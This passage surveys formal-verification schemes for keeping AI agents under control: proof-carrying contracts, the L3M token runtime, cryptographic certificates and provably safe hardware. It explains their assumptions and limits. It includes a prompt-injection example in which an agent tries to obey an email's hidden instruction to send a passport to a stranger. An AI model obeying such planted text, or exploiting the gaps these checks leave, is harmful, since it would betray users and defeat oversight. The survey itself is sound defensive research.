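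A host that runs only pure functions has already adopted part of this design, because a pure function can only return an answer, not act on it. The host still needs a check between the answer and any action, and that check is often harder than comparing 200 with 100. To catch the backdoor in the billing function, a mediator would have to calculate the charge itself, and then the host wouldn't need the stranger's function. For a program that steers a vehicle, a mediator could block sharp turns at high speed, but no request would specify the correct angle. The design is most useful where recognising a right answer is much easier than finding one.

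### Contracts, tokens and certificates for AI agents

Three other proposals from 2026 apply similar ideas to AI agents that book travel, edit files or make payments.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require an agent to prove that each action respects an agreed contract. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Before each action, a system called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove:

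for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′).

Here `i` is the agent's request, `s` is the situation before the action, and `D` describes every situation `s′` that could arise during it. `C` means that the contract is respected. If the agent has committed €900, it can prove that a booking of at most €1,100 is acceptable, because the total can't exceed €2,000. No proof exists for a limit of €1,101. The agent may not see everything, so its proof must cover every `s` that fits what it sees. It must also prove that `D` allows at least one `s′`. Otherwise, a request that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because any statement about every member of an empty set is true.

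The Airlock doesn't have to detect bad intentions. In the example, an email contains a hidden instruction to send the passport to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but it can't prove that the stranger is the consulate, so the passport isn't sent.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built at Amazon for agents that write their own tools. An agent receives a *token* for each thing it may do, such as reading certain folders or contacting certain websites, and no operation works without the right token. The type of any program the agent writes must state which kinds of access the program needs. For example, a program that counts unfinished tasks in a set of files needs only permission to read them. If it also tried to fetch a web page without declaring this, it would fail the type check. The program can use only the tokens its author already has, so an agent can't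 give itself more access by writing a tool.

L3M also contains a small working mediator. Agents can write pure functions called *hooks*, which receive an event, such as an incoming message, and return a recommendation, such as to ignore or forward the message. The runtime carries out the recommendation only if it is allowed for that event.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof to an agent's action. His method turns a condition into a formula that equals zero if the condition holds and is positive if it doesn't. Suppose that a total must equal the price plus a fee, and must not exceed €2,000. The formula is

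(total − price − fee)² + r,

where `r` is 0 if the total is within the limit and 1 otherwise. With a total of 900, a price of 850 and a fee of 50, the formula gives 0. If the fee is really 60, it gives 100. Adding the parts expresses "and", because parts that are never negative add up to zero only if each is zero. Multiplying them would express "or". The agent then proves that it has values that make the formula zero, and the receiver can check this without repeating the calculation. With a suitable kind of proof, the price and fee can even stay secret.

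| Proposal | What is proved | What is assumed | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (Ciliberto and colleagues) | The contract holds throughout, whatever the agent tries | The models cover everything the tools can do, and the agent can't get around the Airlock | A version formalised in Lean, with public code and proofs |
| L3M (Eisenach and colleagues) | Individual checks, for example that no file path leads out of the agent's folders | The compiler, Linux and other software are correct, and the checks work together as intended | A working runtime, tested on 37 tasks |
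| Certificates (Gabbay) | The formula is zero exactly when the condition holds | The translation into cryptographic form is correct, and the cryptography is secure | The mathematics and small examples, but no full implementation |

L3M is the only one of the three with measurements of how much work its restrictions prevent. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents 37 computer tasks, with three attempts at each. L3M solved 41.7% with a *shell*, which runs arbitrary commands, and 27.0% when the agents had only tools whose actions the runtime could undo or a token had limited in advance. Also preventing agents from loading their own programs reduced this to 24.3%, a difference of about one task, which could easily be chance. Claude Code, an established system running the same language model without permission checks, solved 59.5%, probably partly because nobody had tuned L3M. The drop from 41.7%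 to 27.0% is better evidence of how much the restrictions prevent, because both figures come from L3M.

Eisenach and colleagues say that they have not proved that loading a malicious program is harmless, and that nothing in L3M establishes that an agent's work is correct. The travel contract has a similar limit. No formula defines a good hotel, so an AI model rates each one from photographs and reviews, and the contract treats the rating as correct. If a bad hotel has flattering photographs and gets an 8, the agent's proof will be valid even though the family gets a bad hotel.

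### Should powerful computers run only proven code?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would require proofs before any potentially dangerous AI could run. Powerful hardware would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met agreed safety standards. They apply the same idea to other equipment. For example, if terrorists used AI to design a virus, a DNA synthesizer would not produce it without a proof of safety.

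Tegmark and Omohundro's case depends on the fact that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false statement. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both the program and the proof, as long as they controlled the specification and the checker. Checkers can be very simple. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for general mathematics that is only 300 lines of Python.

They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if no proof of safety exists, there must be a way to violate safety that a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

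Failing to find a proof that a system is safe is weak evidence that it is dangerous. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists for a safe system, but not that anyone can find or store it. The shortest proof might amount to checking every state, and even the four cells of the seven-operation language can have 2^256 states.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected most verified programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which are too messy to reason about. AI would first learn with a network and then convert what it had learned into ordinary code. In 2023 they saw generating the code and the proofs as the hard steps. Proofs have since become much easier to produce, as Ebner's work with AI agents showed, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

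The main objection to the plan is that nobody can yet write down what "safe" means for an open-ended task. Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and propose starting with easier ones, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer. That requirement is precise, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who tricked an employee into revealing a password. For the DNA machine, the specification would have to define which sequences could harm people, including ones nobody has made before.

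Even a good specification has to describe the world through a model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that a proof covers the model, and the physical world may behave differently. Hu and colleagues similarly do not rely on proofs about drivers, because no model of real hardware is complete. Tegmark and Omohundro accept part of the problem. They call for future research on measuring and limiting the errors in physical models, and on proving that the probability of a bad outcome stays below a chosen level.

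Ciliberto and colleagues offer a partial answer to the difficulty of writing specifications. Describing an unacceptable result is often easier than writing rules for every action that might lead to it. People can recognise a car crash, for instance, more easily than they can list every situation in which braking could cause one. Many tasks are also repetitive, so people could review a contract for payments or hotel bookings once and then reuse it. This works if someone can list the unacceptable results in advance, as the family could for its budget and passport. An agent asked to run a company or develop a new drug could cause harm in ways that nobody thought to put in the contract.
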